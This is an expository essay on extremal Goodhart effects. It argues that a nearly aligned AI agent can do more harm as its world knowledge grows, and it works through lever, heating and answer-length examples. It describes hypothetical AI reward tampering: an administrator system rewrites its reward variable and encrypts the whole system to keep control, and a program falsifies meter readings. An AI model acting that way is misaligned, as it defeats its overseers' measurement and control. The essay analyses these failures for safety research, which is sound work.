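# World Knowledge, Optimization Power and Extremal Goodhart Effects in Nearly Aligned Agents

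## Why more knowledge could make a slightly wrong goal more dangerous

A nearly aligned agent, usually an AI system, pursues a goal close but not identical to the one its designers intended. One worry in AI safety research is that such an agent can do more harm as it learns more about the world, even if its goal doesn't change. This worry is related to Goodhart's law, which Everitt and Hutter (2018) quote in its usual wording in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Of the four kinds of Goodhart failure that researchers distinguish, the most relevant here is *extremal Goodhart*, in which a measure that tracks the goal on ordinary outcomes stops tracking it on extreme ones.

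### The terms, in one house

Suppose a family leaves its house empty for the winter and puts a program in charge of the heating, hot water and lights, telling it to keep the energy bill as low as possible.

The *intended goal* is what the people an agent acts for want. When written as a function that scores outcomes, it is also called *true utility*. Here, the family wants a cheap winter and a sound house in spring. The *proxy* is the function the agent actually optimizes, which here is the bill. The program is *nearly aligned* because in almost everything it might do, such as turning off lights in empty rooms or letting the water tank cool, lowering the bill also serves the intended goal. However, the bill doesn't reflect the condition of the pipes.

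An agent can be "nearly aligned" in several senses. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines one exactly for a world with finitely many states: the agent's value for a randomly drawn state differs from the human value with probability at most β. This limits how often the two value functions disagree, but not by how much.

A *world model* is the agent's knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. The program knows, say, that lowering the thermostat by one degree saves a certain amount of gas. Engineers use the term for many kinds of system, from learned simulators to video generators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. We can therefore distinguish two sets of outcomes. The *feasible set* contains whatever physics and resources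 allow, whether or not the agent knows how to bring it about. A freezing house in January is feasible because the boiler's service menu has an option to switch off frost protection. The *reachable set* contains the outcomes the agent can bring about on purpose, given what it knows. Until the program learns about the service menu, the lowest temperature it can reach is the thermostat's minimum of, say, seven degrees.

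*Optimization power* is how strongly an agent can concentrate outcomes on those that score highest on its proxy. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring it in bits. His method finds the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved, then takes the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. If the house has 1,024 combinations of settings and the program achieves the single cheapest one, it has exerted ten bits. The count depends on what we assume would happen without the agent, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, defines them relative to a default distribution of outcomes.

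Cross and colleagues express the same idea with an adjustable number, k. At k = 0, their optimizer leaves the probability distribution over states unchanged. As k grows, it shifts probability toward the states the agent values most. In one version, the optimizer multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × score), then rescales the results to add up to one. If two equally likely states have scores of 0 and 1 (invented numbers), the higher-scoring state has a probability of 50% at k = 0, about 73% at k = 1 and over 99.99% at k = 10.

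### The argument

1. The proxy differs from the intended goal somewhere.
2. Knowledge turns feasible outcomes into reachable ones.
3. The agent picks the reachable outcome that its proxy scores highest.
4. High-scoring outcomes lie disproportionately where proxy and goal differ.
5. So more knowledge can lower true utility although the goal has not changed.

In the house example, the program works well until it reads the boiler's manual and learns how to switch off the frost protection. It then does so, which gives the family their lowest bill ever but causes the pipes to burst.

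Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical case with more at stake. An automated system administrator patches software and fends off attacks. Its reward function was carefully written, and it was well trained before its release. While inspecting a suspicious process, it notices that a variable in memory correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It finds that changing the variable raises the reward far beyond the normal range, so it begins to encrypt the whole system to prevent anything from lowering the value again. This new knowledge changes its behavior even though nobody has changed its goal.

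If new knowledge only adds to the set of outcomes an agent can reach, the highest proxy score it can achieve will either rise or stay the same. The true utility of the outcome with that score can still fall, unless the proxy and the true goal rank outcomes the same way.

Perfectly optimizing a proxy means, by definition, picking the reachable outcome that scores highest. This is an idealization, and how closely a real system fits it is an open question. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system does not explicitly optimize anything once deployed, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

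The claim that knowledge enlarges the reachable set is also partly true by definition, since "reachable" means reachable given what the agent knows. The empirical question is whether a given agent is held back by ignorance or by something else, such as a lack of money or time to think.

The claim that the proxy is wrong somewhere needs only a little evidence. Everitt and Hutter give four reasons to expect errors. Designers do not fully know their own preferences. Bugs and limits on time and computing power keep them from programming in all the preferences they do know. The reward function depends only on the agent's actions and observations, not on the state of the world. And the agent's actions may affect things the designer never meant them to, including the reward function itself.

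Nearly all the disagreement is about the fourth step. The step is plausible because designers check a proxy against outcomes they have seen or can imagine, and new knowledge brings other kinds of outcomes within reach. Picking the top score also favors outcomes whose score is too high. But the step does not always hold. If the proxy were never off by more than some small amount ε on any outcome, the agent's choice would fall short of the best reachable outcome by at most 2ε in true utility (ε for overrating what it picked, ε for underrating what it passed over), however much it learned. A proxy that is only rarely wrong offers no such protection, since a single badly misjudged outcome is enough if it has the top score. The step therefore needs further conditions, like those in a theorem on omitted attributes, which gives one set of conditions under which leaving something out is ruinous.

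Everitt and Hutter also prove an inequality that helps to show where the trouble enters:

true value ≥ μ-intelligence − misalignment

Everitt and Hutter define an agent's true value as its expected true utility. Its μ-intelligence is its expected proxy score in the actual environment, μ, and knowledge of that environment typically raises it. Misalignment is the expected gap between the proxy and true utility functions over the histories that the agent's own behavior produces. An agent can therefore become more misaligned while both functions stay fixed, merely because it now reaches situations where they differ. True value is at least μ-intelligence minus misalignment. With invented figures, learning might raise μ-intelligence from 0.5 to 0.9 and misalignment from 0.1 to 0.8, which would lower the guaranteed true value from 0.4 to 0.1. The actual value may be well above this minimum. Everitt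 and Hutter think it was for most AI systems of their day, whose poor proxies would have been harmful "if optimized in the extreme" but which were too limited to optimize them that far.

### Does knowledge really extend reach?

Marklund and colleagues define an uninformed policy as one that carries no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. Their example is a humanoid robot whose movements come from a randomly initialized neural network, so it falls over and lies there. Such a policy is useless, but it also "lacks the ability to produce extremely bad outcomes", which is why they attribute catastrophic risk to competence.

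For more able agents there is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that one can work out from the agent's choices alone how its environment responds to actions. If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, the error in the recovered figure is at most

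√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that can reliably reach distant outcomes must know a lot about the world. For example, if p = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, an agent competent at goals of 51 steps must have a model accurate to about 0.10, and one competent at goals of 5,001 steps must have a model accurate to about 0.01.

The same formula allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. At p = 0.001 and 51 steps, the permitted error is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may not know that the transition exists. Richens and colleagues also make this point. An agent can therefore perform well on ordinary tasks for a long time without having discovered its most unusual options.

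The theorem shows that knowledge is necessary for long reach, but not that it is sufficient. It also assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full observation and shows that even competence at goals built from only two different subgoals requires such knowledge.

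A small amount of information can have large consequences, even though it gives only limited control. Touchette and Lloyd (1999) showed in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller gathers from a system lets it reduce the system's entropy (roughly, the uncertainty about its state) by at most one bit more than a controller that takes no measurements could. This limits how precisely the controller can fix the state, but not how much the resulting state matters to anyone. For example, the combination of a safe with about a million possible settings is only about twenty bits, but it gives whoever learns it access to everything inside.

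### More capable in what way?

"More capable" can mean that an agent knows more, searches harder, or has more resources. The house program knows more once it has read the manual. It searches harder if it tries ten thousand heating schedules against its old model instead of ten. It has more resources if the family installs motorized shutters, which change the feasible set. All three can lower the bill, and each can lead to an outcome the family would hate.

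The usual measures of optimization power do not distinguish it from world knowledge. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how Yudkowsky's measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Another objected that it ignores the number of trials. A later commenter proposed using "power" for what can be observed from outside and "effort" for the resources used in the search behind it. The parameter k in Cross and colleagues' model also does not represent knowledge separately.

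The line between knowing and searching is blurry. A chess program has the complete rules from the start but has to compute some wins before it can play for them, and one could fairly call the result of that computation new knowledge. The distinction is still useful when comparing AI models. A larger model trained for longer on more data probably differs from a smaller one in both knowledge and search ability, so if it does more damage with the same proxy, that alone does not show that knowledge was the cause.

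### Knowing what people want

Knowing how the world works is also different from knowing what people want. Marklund and colleagues assume in their model that the proxy is statistically independent of the environment, given the designer's true preferences. Under this assumption, the agent's only information about those preferences is what the designer supplied at the start, so it can learn everything about its surroundings without the proxy getting any closer to the intended goal.

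Knowledge of the world includes knowledge of what people want. The house program might read the family's email and learn that they dread burst pipes, but it would still be scored on the bill. Learning about someone's wishes changes what an agent aims at only if the proxy refers to those wishes or someone updates the proxy to reflect them. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy, using an agent that keeps learning preferences as it acts by taking feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and picking up clues from its environment. Learning more could make such an agent less dangerous. The five steps don't describe this case because they hold the goal fixed.

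An agent need not be hostile to cause this kind of harm. Marklund and colleagues attribute the catastrophes they have in mind to strong optimization of a goal that is merely off target, and note that an agent working directly against the designer's preferences would typically do far worse. Everitt and Hutter compare a powerful AI system to the fairy-tale genie who grants a wish too literally. The agent need not want power either. A program that switches off a boiler's frost protection gains no power over anybody. Whether advanced AI systems would seek to accumulate power is the subject of a separate literature, and the danger is greater if they would.

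The following cases start with a single decision, then move to formal models, and finally to experiments with trained agents. For each, we ask what knowledge changes and what happens to true utility.

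## One decision made with more and with less knowledge

An agent runs a machine for its owner and must choose one of eleven actions. The safe action scores 5 on the agent's proxy and 5 on the owner's intended goal. Each of the other ten actions is to pull one of ten levers that look alike. Nine levers do nothing and score 0 on both counts. The tenth, the live lever, scores 20 on the proxy and −50 on the intended goal. The agent knows what the live lever is worth to it, but not which lever it is. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

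If the agent knows nothing more, a pull finds the live lever one time in ten, so its expected proxy score is 20/10 = 2. The safe action is worth 5, so the agent takes it. Now suppose the agent finds evidence that rules out some of the dud levers and leaves k possible levers. The expected proxy score of a pull is then 20/k, which is more than 5 when k is below 4.

| Levers in play (k) | Proxy value of a pull | Agent's choice | Expected true utility |
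|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | safe | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | safe | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | a tie; say safe | 5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | pull | −16.7 |
| 2 | 10 | pull | −25 |
| 1 | 20 | pull | −50 |

The proxy, the intended goal and the machine are the same in every row. The owner loses nothing until the seventh dud is ruled out, and then loses 21.7. An owner who watched the agent's behavior through the first six would see no sign of trouble. The proxy score wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it never falls as k shrinks.

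Other kinds of evidence do harm sooner. Suppose the agent can test a single lever before it chooses. One time in ten it finds the live lever and pulls it. Otherwise, pulling one of the nine remaining levers has an expected proxy score of about 2.2, so the agent takes the safe option, which scores 5. The test raises the expected proxy score from 5 to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, but lowers the owner's expected true utility by 5.5, from 5 to 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5.

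### Why the agent gains from the test

The agent gains 1.5 from the test by its own score, and a general theorem guarantees that it could not have lost. I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility as the decision-maker calculates it. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use all the available evidence instead of part of it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea earlier, in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

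To prove this, for each act a and each possible result r of the observation, let V(a, r) be the probability of r multiplied by the expected utility of a once r is known.

- Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all results, and expects max over a of Σ V(a, r), where the sum runs over r.
- Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects Σ of max over a of V(a, r).

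Let a\* be the best act without the observation. The agent can ignore the observation and still choose a\*, so for every result r the best act is worth at least V(a\*, r). Summing over all results gives the theorem. The gain is strictly positive unless a\* is still a best act after every result.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* explains that the proof assumes the observation costs nothing and leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Knowledge can also provoke other people, since someone who knows the combination of a vault becomes worth threatening. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" for a single decision-maker.

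The most important assumption here is that the decision-maker, after updating correctly on the result, takes the act they judge best. Free information can hurt someone like Skyrms's imagined "compulsive loser", who updates correctly but then picks the act with the lowest expected utility.

### Where the proof breaks

Let T(a, r) be the same quantity as V(a, r), but with the owner's true utility in place of the proxy. After result r, the agent takes the act a(r) that maximizes V. For the proof to work for the owner, T(a(r), r) would have to be at least T(a\*, r) for every result, or gains on other results would have to make up for any shortfalls. Neither is guaranteed. In the one-lever test, the agent updates correctly and usually chooses well, but when it finds the live lever, it picks the act that is worst for the owner. Pulling the lever contributes 0.1 × (−50) = −5 to the owner's expected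 utility, where playing safe would have contributed 0.5. That difference accounts for the entire loss of 5.5.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell extended the theorem from "some information or none" to comparisons between experiments. One experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to its results, without knowing the truth, could reproduce the other's results. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) restates Blackwell's theorem: the more informative experiment is at least as good in every decision problem, provided that the person whose loss we count picks the best action at every belief. The paper then drops that condition. In its setting, an experimenter gathers the data and someone else's fixed rule turns the data into an action, as when a company runs a drug trial and a regulator applies a test.

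For rules that depend only on beliefs, and a finite number of possible states, they find the exact condition under which more information never hurts. The experimenter's expected utility, given what the rule would do, must be a convex function of those beliefs. This means that between any two beliefs, the function never rises above the straight line that joins its values at those beliefs.

The lever example fails this condition. Suppose the agent's belief moves in a straight line from equal probability on all ten levers to certainty about one, so that the probability p of that lever rises from 0.1 to 1. The agent's expected score stays at 5 until p = 1/4 and then rises along 20p to 20, so it is convex. The owner's expected utility also stays at 5 until p = 1/4, but then drops to −12.5 and falls to −50 at p = 1. It is not convex, because its value of 5 at p = 1/4 is far above the line that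 joins its two ends.

Iqbal and Rainforth conclude that an experimenter who prefers less informative data in such a case is "not irrational", because the only change is who acts. The same reasoning applies to an owner who would prefer that the agent not test the levers.

They also split the experimenter's expected loss into the loss that would remain after the best possible use of the data and the extra loss that arises because the rule uses the data differently. In the lever example, the best choice is to play safe whatever the data, so the owner has nothing to gain from information and the extra loss accounts for the whole fall of up to 55 points. The example is unusually bleak because in most situations a principal (the economists' word for the person an agent acts for) stands to gain something from what the agent knows.

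### Informing an agent whose interests differ

Economists have studied this trade-off for decades. Ball and Gao (2023) use the classical model of delegation from Bengt Holmström's 1977 work, in which a principal hands decisions to an agent with better information and biased preferences. The principal has to leave the agent some discretion to make use of that information, and the bias then affects how the agent uses it. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares delegating with asking the agent for advice. Delegating is better for the principal as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty, so a principal who knows little has reason to accept some misalignment.

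Dessein compares two ways of using a better-informed agent. Green (1982), in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, asks what happens when the agent's information improves. In Green's model, an agent observes something and reports it, truthfully or not, to a planner who has announced in advance how each report will affect the decision.

Green's example has two equally likely states and two acts. The agent and the planner both want act 1 in state 1 and act 2 in state 2, and neither gets anything from a mismatch. They differ only in how much they value each match. A match in state 1 is worth 4 to the agent and 2 to the planner, and a match in state 2 is worth 2 to the agent and 4 to the planner.

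With a coarse signal, the agent learns that one of the states has probability 3/4. Both parties then want to follow the signal, and the planner's expected utility is 9/4. A finer signal splits "probably state 2" into two equally likely messages, "certainly state 2" and "even chances". At even chances, the agent prefers act 1 but the planner prefers act 2. If the planner lets the agent choose, the agent's expected utility rises from 9/4 to 5/2 and the planner's falls to 2. No other plan is better for the planner, since ignoring the agent and always taking act 2 also yields 2.

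The planner and the agent here are nearly aligned in a strong sense, because they agree on the right act whenever they know the state. As the agent's knowledge grows, the planner's expected utility falls from 9/4 to 2, then rises to 3 when complete information ends the conflict. In the lever example, the agent and the owner disagree about a known outcome, not just about how to gamble on unknown ones, so the owner does worst when the agent is certain.

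Unlike the lever owner, the planner can always ignore the reports and secure the 2 that was available without any information. Green proves that when each signal has only two possible results, a more informative signal never hurts the planner. The one-lever test also has two results, but it hurts the owner because the agent acts on the result directly, without needing anyone to accept its report.

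Andrew Postlewaite, in a comment that follows Green's paper, constructs one case in which better information helps both parties and another in which it hurts both. In the harmful case there are four states, and the parties' interests coincide as long as the agent can tell only which pair of states it is in. Once the agent can see the exact state, their interests conflict completely over the two acts they had been using, so the planner has to use other acts that are mediocre for everyone.

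### How much the agent has to care

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI system is aligned enough to delegate to. Delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, but much less can be enough for particular kinds of decision.

In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. If she decides, she opens it and expects 2. Bob learns one value that is not in the box, but he values opening it either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, each with probability one half. If he decides, Alice expects 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should keep the decision. Without the extra information, Bob would open the box half the time and leave it shut half the time, and Alice would expect only 1. Knowledge almost doubles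 her expected payoff from letting this misaligned agent decide, because his bias is modest compared with the payoffs and what he learns often changes his decision in the direction she would want.

We can put a figure on "aligned enough" for the levers too. Split the live lever's true score of −50 into a gain of 20 and a harm of 70. So far the proxy has left out the harm entirely. Suppose instead that it gives the harm a weight w, where 0 means that the agent ignores the harm and 1 means that it cares as much as the owner. The live lever now scores 20 − 70w on the proxy. Even an agent that knows exactly which lever is live will play safe if

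20 − 70w < 5, which means w > 15/70, or about 0.21.

The agent needs to give the harm only a little more than a fifth of the weight the owner gives it. With k levers still in play, the required weight is (20 − 5k)/70, which is about 0.07 for three levers and 0.14 for two. The more the agent knows, the more closely aligned the owner needs it to be, but only up to a ceiling. An agent with w = 0.1 plays safe with three levers in play and pulls with two, so it could pass a test with three and still do damage with two.

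The ceiling depends on how tempting the harmful option is, because the required weight is (gain − safe score)/harm. A lever with a gain of 200 and a harm of 250 leaves the owner with −50, the same as the original harmful lever, but keeping the agent away from it takes a weight of 195/250 = 0.78. Discovering a more tempting lever can therefore raise the required weight above 0.21, the ceiling for learning more about the original ten levers.

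An owner can withhold information, raise w, or limit how hard the agent searches. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) models a principal who pays both to choose what an agent learns and to shift the agent's tastes toward her own, through training, screening or internal controls. Controlling information and shifting tastes can be substitutes, as in the lever example, where an owner who has raised w above 0.21 has no reason to hide anything. They are complements when the agent's knowledge is valuable but only an agent that cares enough would use it well.

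Misalignment has a more predictable effect than information does. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) defines one agent as more misaligned than another if it disagrees with the principal over a strictly wider range of beliefs. If the information stays the same, the principal never gets a higher payoff from delegating to the more misaligned agent than to the less misaligned one. Similarly, lowering w in the lever example never raises the owner's expected utility.

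### Knowledge that reveals the harm

In the original problem, the agent learned where the gain was. Suppose instead that it has yet to learn about the harm. It knows which lever yields the gain of 20 but not that the lever also causes 70 of harm, so it pulls the lever and the owner gets −50. An agent with w = 1, whose goal is exactly right, would do the same.

Then the agent learns about the harm. If w is above 0.21, it switches to the safe action and true utility rises from −50 to 5. If w is below 0.21, it still pulls, so learning about the harm doesn't help. The same threshold determines whether learning about the gain is dangerous.

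The required weight is much smaller when a harmless alternative offers the same gain. Suppose all ten levers yield a gain of 20, and one of them also causes 70 of harm. An agent that doesn't know which one is harmful pulls a lever at random, and the owner expects 20 − 7 = 13. An agent that does know will avoid the harmful lever if w is even slightly above zero, because the other nine offer the same gain without the penalty, and the owner gets 20. If w is exactly zero, the agent has no reason to avoid the harmful lever, even though it knows which one it is.

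The order in which an agent learns things can therefore matter a lot. An agent with w = 0.5 that discovers the gain before the harm is dangerous until it discovers the harm, but it is never dangerous if it discovers both together. With w = 0.1, the agent becomes dangerous once it discovers the gain, whatever else it learns about the lever.

### More information about the wrong things

Developers usually judge a world model by its average predictive accuracy over a large body of data. The forum post *More accurate models can be worse* argues that better average accuracy does not necessarily help an agent that relies on the model. In one example, a hungry tourist has a map of restaurants and sights, and a villain swaps it for a thick book that lists who lives in every house in the city. The book contains far more information but does not help the tourist find lunch. In another, the villain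 locks the victim in a room with a deadly mechanism and offers a whole library about the mechanism in exchange for the city book. The victim accepts, then learns that the password for the door was on page 152 of the city book.

This doesn't contradict Good or Blackwell. Adding noise to a list of residents can't produce a map of restaurants, or the reverse, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Good's theorem is about adding information to what one already has, and both victims gave some up.

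Identifying the live lever among ten takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). A model could hold millions of bits about the levers' paint, weight and wear without knowing which one is live. If a developer replaced a small model that had this knowledge with a large one that lacked it, the agent would do worse on its proxy, and at w = 0 its owner would be safer. But the large model might instead lack the fact that the lever does harm. If an agent with w = 1 lost this fact but still knew about the gain, its owner would go from 5 to −50. We can't tell from higher overall accuracy alone which of these changes has occurred.

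A commenter on the post objects that accuracy only makes sense relative to a set of questions, and that the right questions are those the decision-making part of the agent will ask. By that standard, the book of residents is a bad model for a tourist. The author replies that in practice developers measure accuracy on sample data, and that in reinforcement learning the data depend on the agent's own decisions, so no fixed set of questions is obviously the right one.

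The commenter's remedy would make the agent better at pursuing its proxy, which is not always what the owner needs. If the proxy gives the harm no weight, the decision-making part never needs to query the model about harm. A model built to answer only the necessary queries would identify the live lever but could leave out the damage entirely. If someone later corrected the proxy, the agent would give the harm weight but would still have to learn which lever causes it.

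## The four kinds of Goodhart failure and what knowledge does to each

Whether learning a new fact makes an agent more harmful depends partly on how the agent's proxy differs from the intended goal. Researchers usually classify these differences with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy.

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting a monetary quantity that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. In a passage that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart writes that he would have expected such relationships to weaken somewhat after the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the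 quantities the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said, in what he calls a "humorous, throwaway line", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

The familiar wording about measures and targets came two decades later. Thomas and Uminsky credit it to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

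Scott Garrabrant argued in a forum post of December 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. He and David Manheim then wrote the idea up as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In a Goodhart effect, as the paper defines it, optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about the true utility G(s) of each state s but can only act on a proxy M(s). The regulator permits only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, and raising c means optimizing harder.

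This regulator wants G but has to use M as a proxy, whereas a nearly aligned agent wants M itself. Designers can use new knowledge to repair the proxy, but the agent will use it to raise its score. Manheim and Garrabrant don't ask what happens as an agent's world model improves, so most of the answers below are inferences from their definitions.

### Regressional failure

Regressional failure happens because picking a high proxy score also picks a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model is

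M = G + noise

where the noise follows a normal distribution. An option with a very high score probably has high true utility, but it probably also got lucky with the noise.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the size of the effect. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected G, given a score of m = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Suppose, for illustration, that G has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. An option that scores 8 is then worth 6 on average, and one that scores 12 is worth 9. The scores overstate G by an average of 2 and 3 points, respectively, but the option that scores 12 is still the better choice. Noise of this kind can waste effort, but it can't make true utility fall as the score rises.

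Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional failure "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score toward typical values to allow for noise, removes the predictable disappointment. In the example above, it would lower 12 to 9 and 8 to 6, leaving the choice unchanged. It can also improve the choice, as in one of their examples, where true utility has a variance of 1 and the score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. If average true utility is zero, an option that scores 9.5 is almost certainly worth −0.5 and an option that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so someone who knows how the noise works will pick the second.

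Better knowledge of the noise therefore helps a designer, provided the estimate is feasible to compute and rests on assumptions that fit the world, two conditions that Demski and Garrabrant stress. That knowledge makes no difference to an agent that wants M, because such an agent values the extra 10 points as much as any others. If the agent's new knowledge only reveals more options of the same kind, the formula implies that true utility will rise on average along with the score. (The last two points are inferences.) Regressional failure with ordinary noise is thus a poor explanation for why a better-informed agent would do more harm.

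### Extremal failure

In extremal failure, optimization pushes the world into states where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. People learned that relationship from ordinary states, and states with an extreme proxy score may be very different from those. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure.

The first is *model insufficiency*, where the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the region people have observed. They write it as M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is best read as the error that the simplification leaves. Gao and colleagues give an example from training language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit.

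Suppose the true quality of an answer of L hundred words is 10L − L², and people have judged only answers of up to 100 words. A straight line, 10L, fits those judgments to within a point. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer length | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 5 | 4.75 |
| 100 words | 10 | 9 |
| 500 words | 50 | 25 |
| 1,000 words | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500 words | 150 | −75 |

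The squared term was always present, but it was too small to matter for short answers. Gao and colleagues report that overlong answers are a real problem in their other experiments.

The second version is a *change in regime*. Here people may have the relationship exactly right for everything they have observed, but a different one applies elsewhere. The paper's formula is

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

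Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its readings no longer track the damage. Another of their examples is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

The empty house from the first section fits the formula well. Suppose each degree of cooling below 20 °C saves the family €40 over the winter, and burst pipes cost €9,000. The proxy is the money saved. Down to 0 °C, where the saving is €800, true utility equals the saving. Below 0 °C, it is the saving minus €9,000. Keeping the house at the thermostat's minimum of 7 °C saves €520. If the program switches off frost protection and the house drops to −3 °C, the saving rises to €920 and true utility falls to −€8,080.

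The two versions differ in how much warning they give. Very careful measurements of short answers could have revealed the slight curve before anyone asked for a long one, but no measurements between 7 °C and 20 °C would have predicted a burst pipe, because the bill is a perfect proxy in that range.

Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failure to the error in estimating a value between known data points (interpolation), and extremal failure to the error in extending a curve beyond the data (extrapolation). They call extremal failure "especially scary" because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning, and a weak optimizer may show no sign of the problem. The agent's own choices can also change abruptly, as the lever agent's did after it ruled out the seventh dud.

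A designer could in principle guard against extremal failure by assigning probabilities to everything that might go wrong in unfamiliar states. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone could trust these probabilities once a powerful optimizer has searched for proposals that look good according to them. They add that human judgment would be no safer under the same optimization, so an AI system that judged values exactly as a person does would still have this problem.

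Extremal failure is where the argument about world knowledge is strongest. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the move into unfamiliar states to selection pressure, and their formulas contain no term for knowledge. But selection can only favor states within the agent's reach, so without the manual no amount of searching would take the house program below 7 °C. (This is an inference.)

More knowledge doesn't have to lead to this outcome. The program might instead have learned from the manual about a cheaper night tariff, which would lower the bill without affecting the pipes. If the family had read the manual first, they could have locked the menu.

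### Causal failure

Two things can be correlated without one causing the other. Causal failure happens when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the proxy's connection to the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways a regulator can break the connection between the proxy and the goal. It can act on a common cause of both, on a step in the causal chain between them, or directly on the proxy. They illustrate the first with two correlated school tests, which we can treat as the proxy and the goal. Suppose each score is the sum of a pupil's general test-taking skill, with a variance of 9, and an independent error, with a variance of 1 (these numbers are also invented). The correlation between the tests is 9/10. If a teacher trains every pupil to the same high level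 of skill, only the errors still vary, and the correlation drops to zero.

Both sets of scores have gone up, though. The first test no longer predicts who will do well on the second, so by the paper's definition this is a Goodhart effect, but nobody is worse off. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point, and add that further effort to raise the first score may be counterproductive. Acting directly on the proxy is worse. A teacher who changes the grades makes them useless as a measure of learning without teaching the students anything.

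Causal knowledge helps someone who wants G avoid causal Goodhart failure. A person who understands why umbrellas and rain go together won't carry an umbrella to end a drought. But an agent that wants M can use the same knowledge to improve M without improving G. The house program can lower its bill only by using less energy until it learns that the smart meter accepts remote corrections. It can then report zero use. The automated system administrator that Everitt and Hutter describe does the equivalent when it finds the variable in memory that holds its reward. Manheim and Garrabrant note that causal failure can occur without uncertainty or misunderstanding, so complete causal knowledge doesn't rule it out.

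Falsifying the measure can also be less destructive than raising it honestly. Once the program can report zero use at any temperature, it gains nothing by freezing the pipes. But the family may face a fraud charge, and an agent that controls its own score may take drastic steps to keep control, as the administrator does when it encrypts the system. Whether this kind of knowledge makes matters better or worse thus depends on what the agent would have done without it. (This too is an inference.)

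### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. Demski and Garrabrant say people most often mean this kind when they cite Goodhart.

Thomas and Uminsky describe how hospitals in England's health service responded to targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s. Some canceled scheduled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Faulty memory could explain some of that gap, but the hospitals' other tactics make it hard to attribute all of it to memory.

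An adversary can also exploit a regulator's measure without touching it. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's proxy is its true utility plus an irrelevant quantity X. The agent knows this, and selects first, favoring states where its own utility multiplied by X is high. Suppose it leaves the regulator two states (the figures are invented):

- In the first, X is 2, the agent's utility is 3 and the regulator's true utility is 5, so the regulator sees a score of 7.
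- In the second, X is −2, the agent's utility is −3 and the regulator's true utility is 8, so the regulator sees a score of 6.

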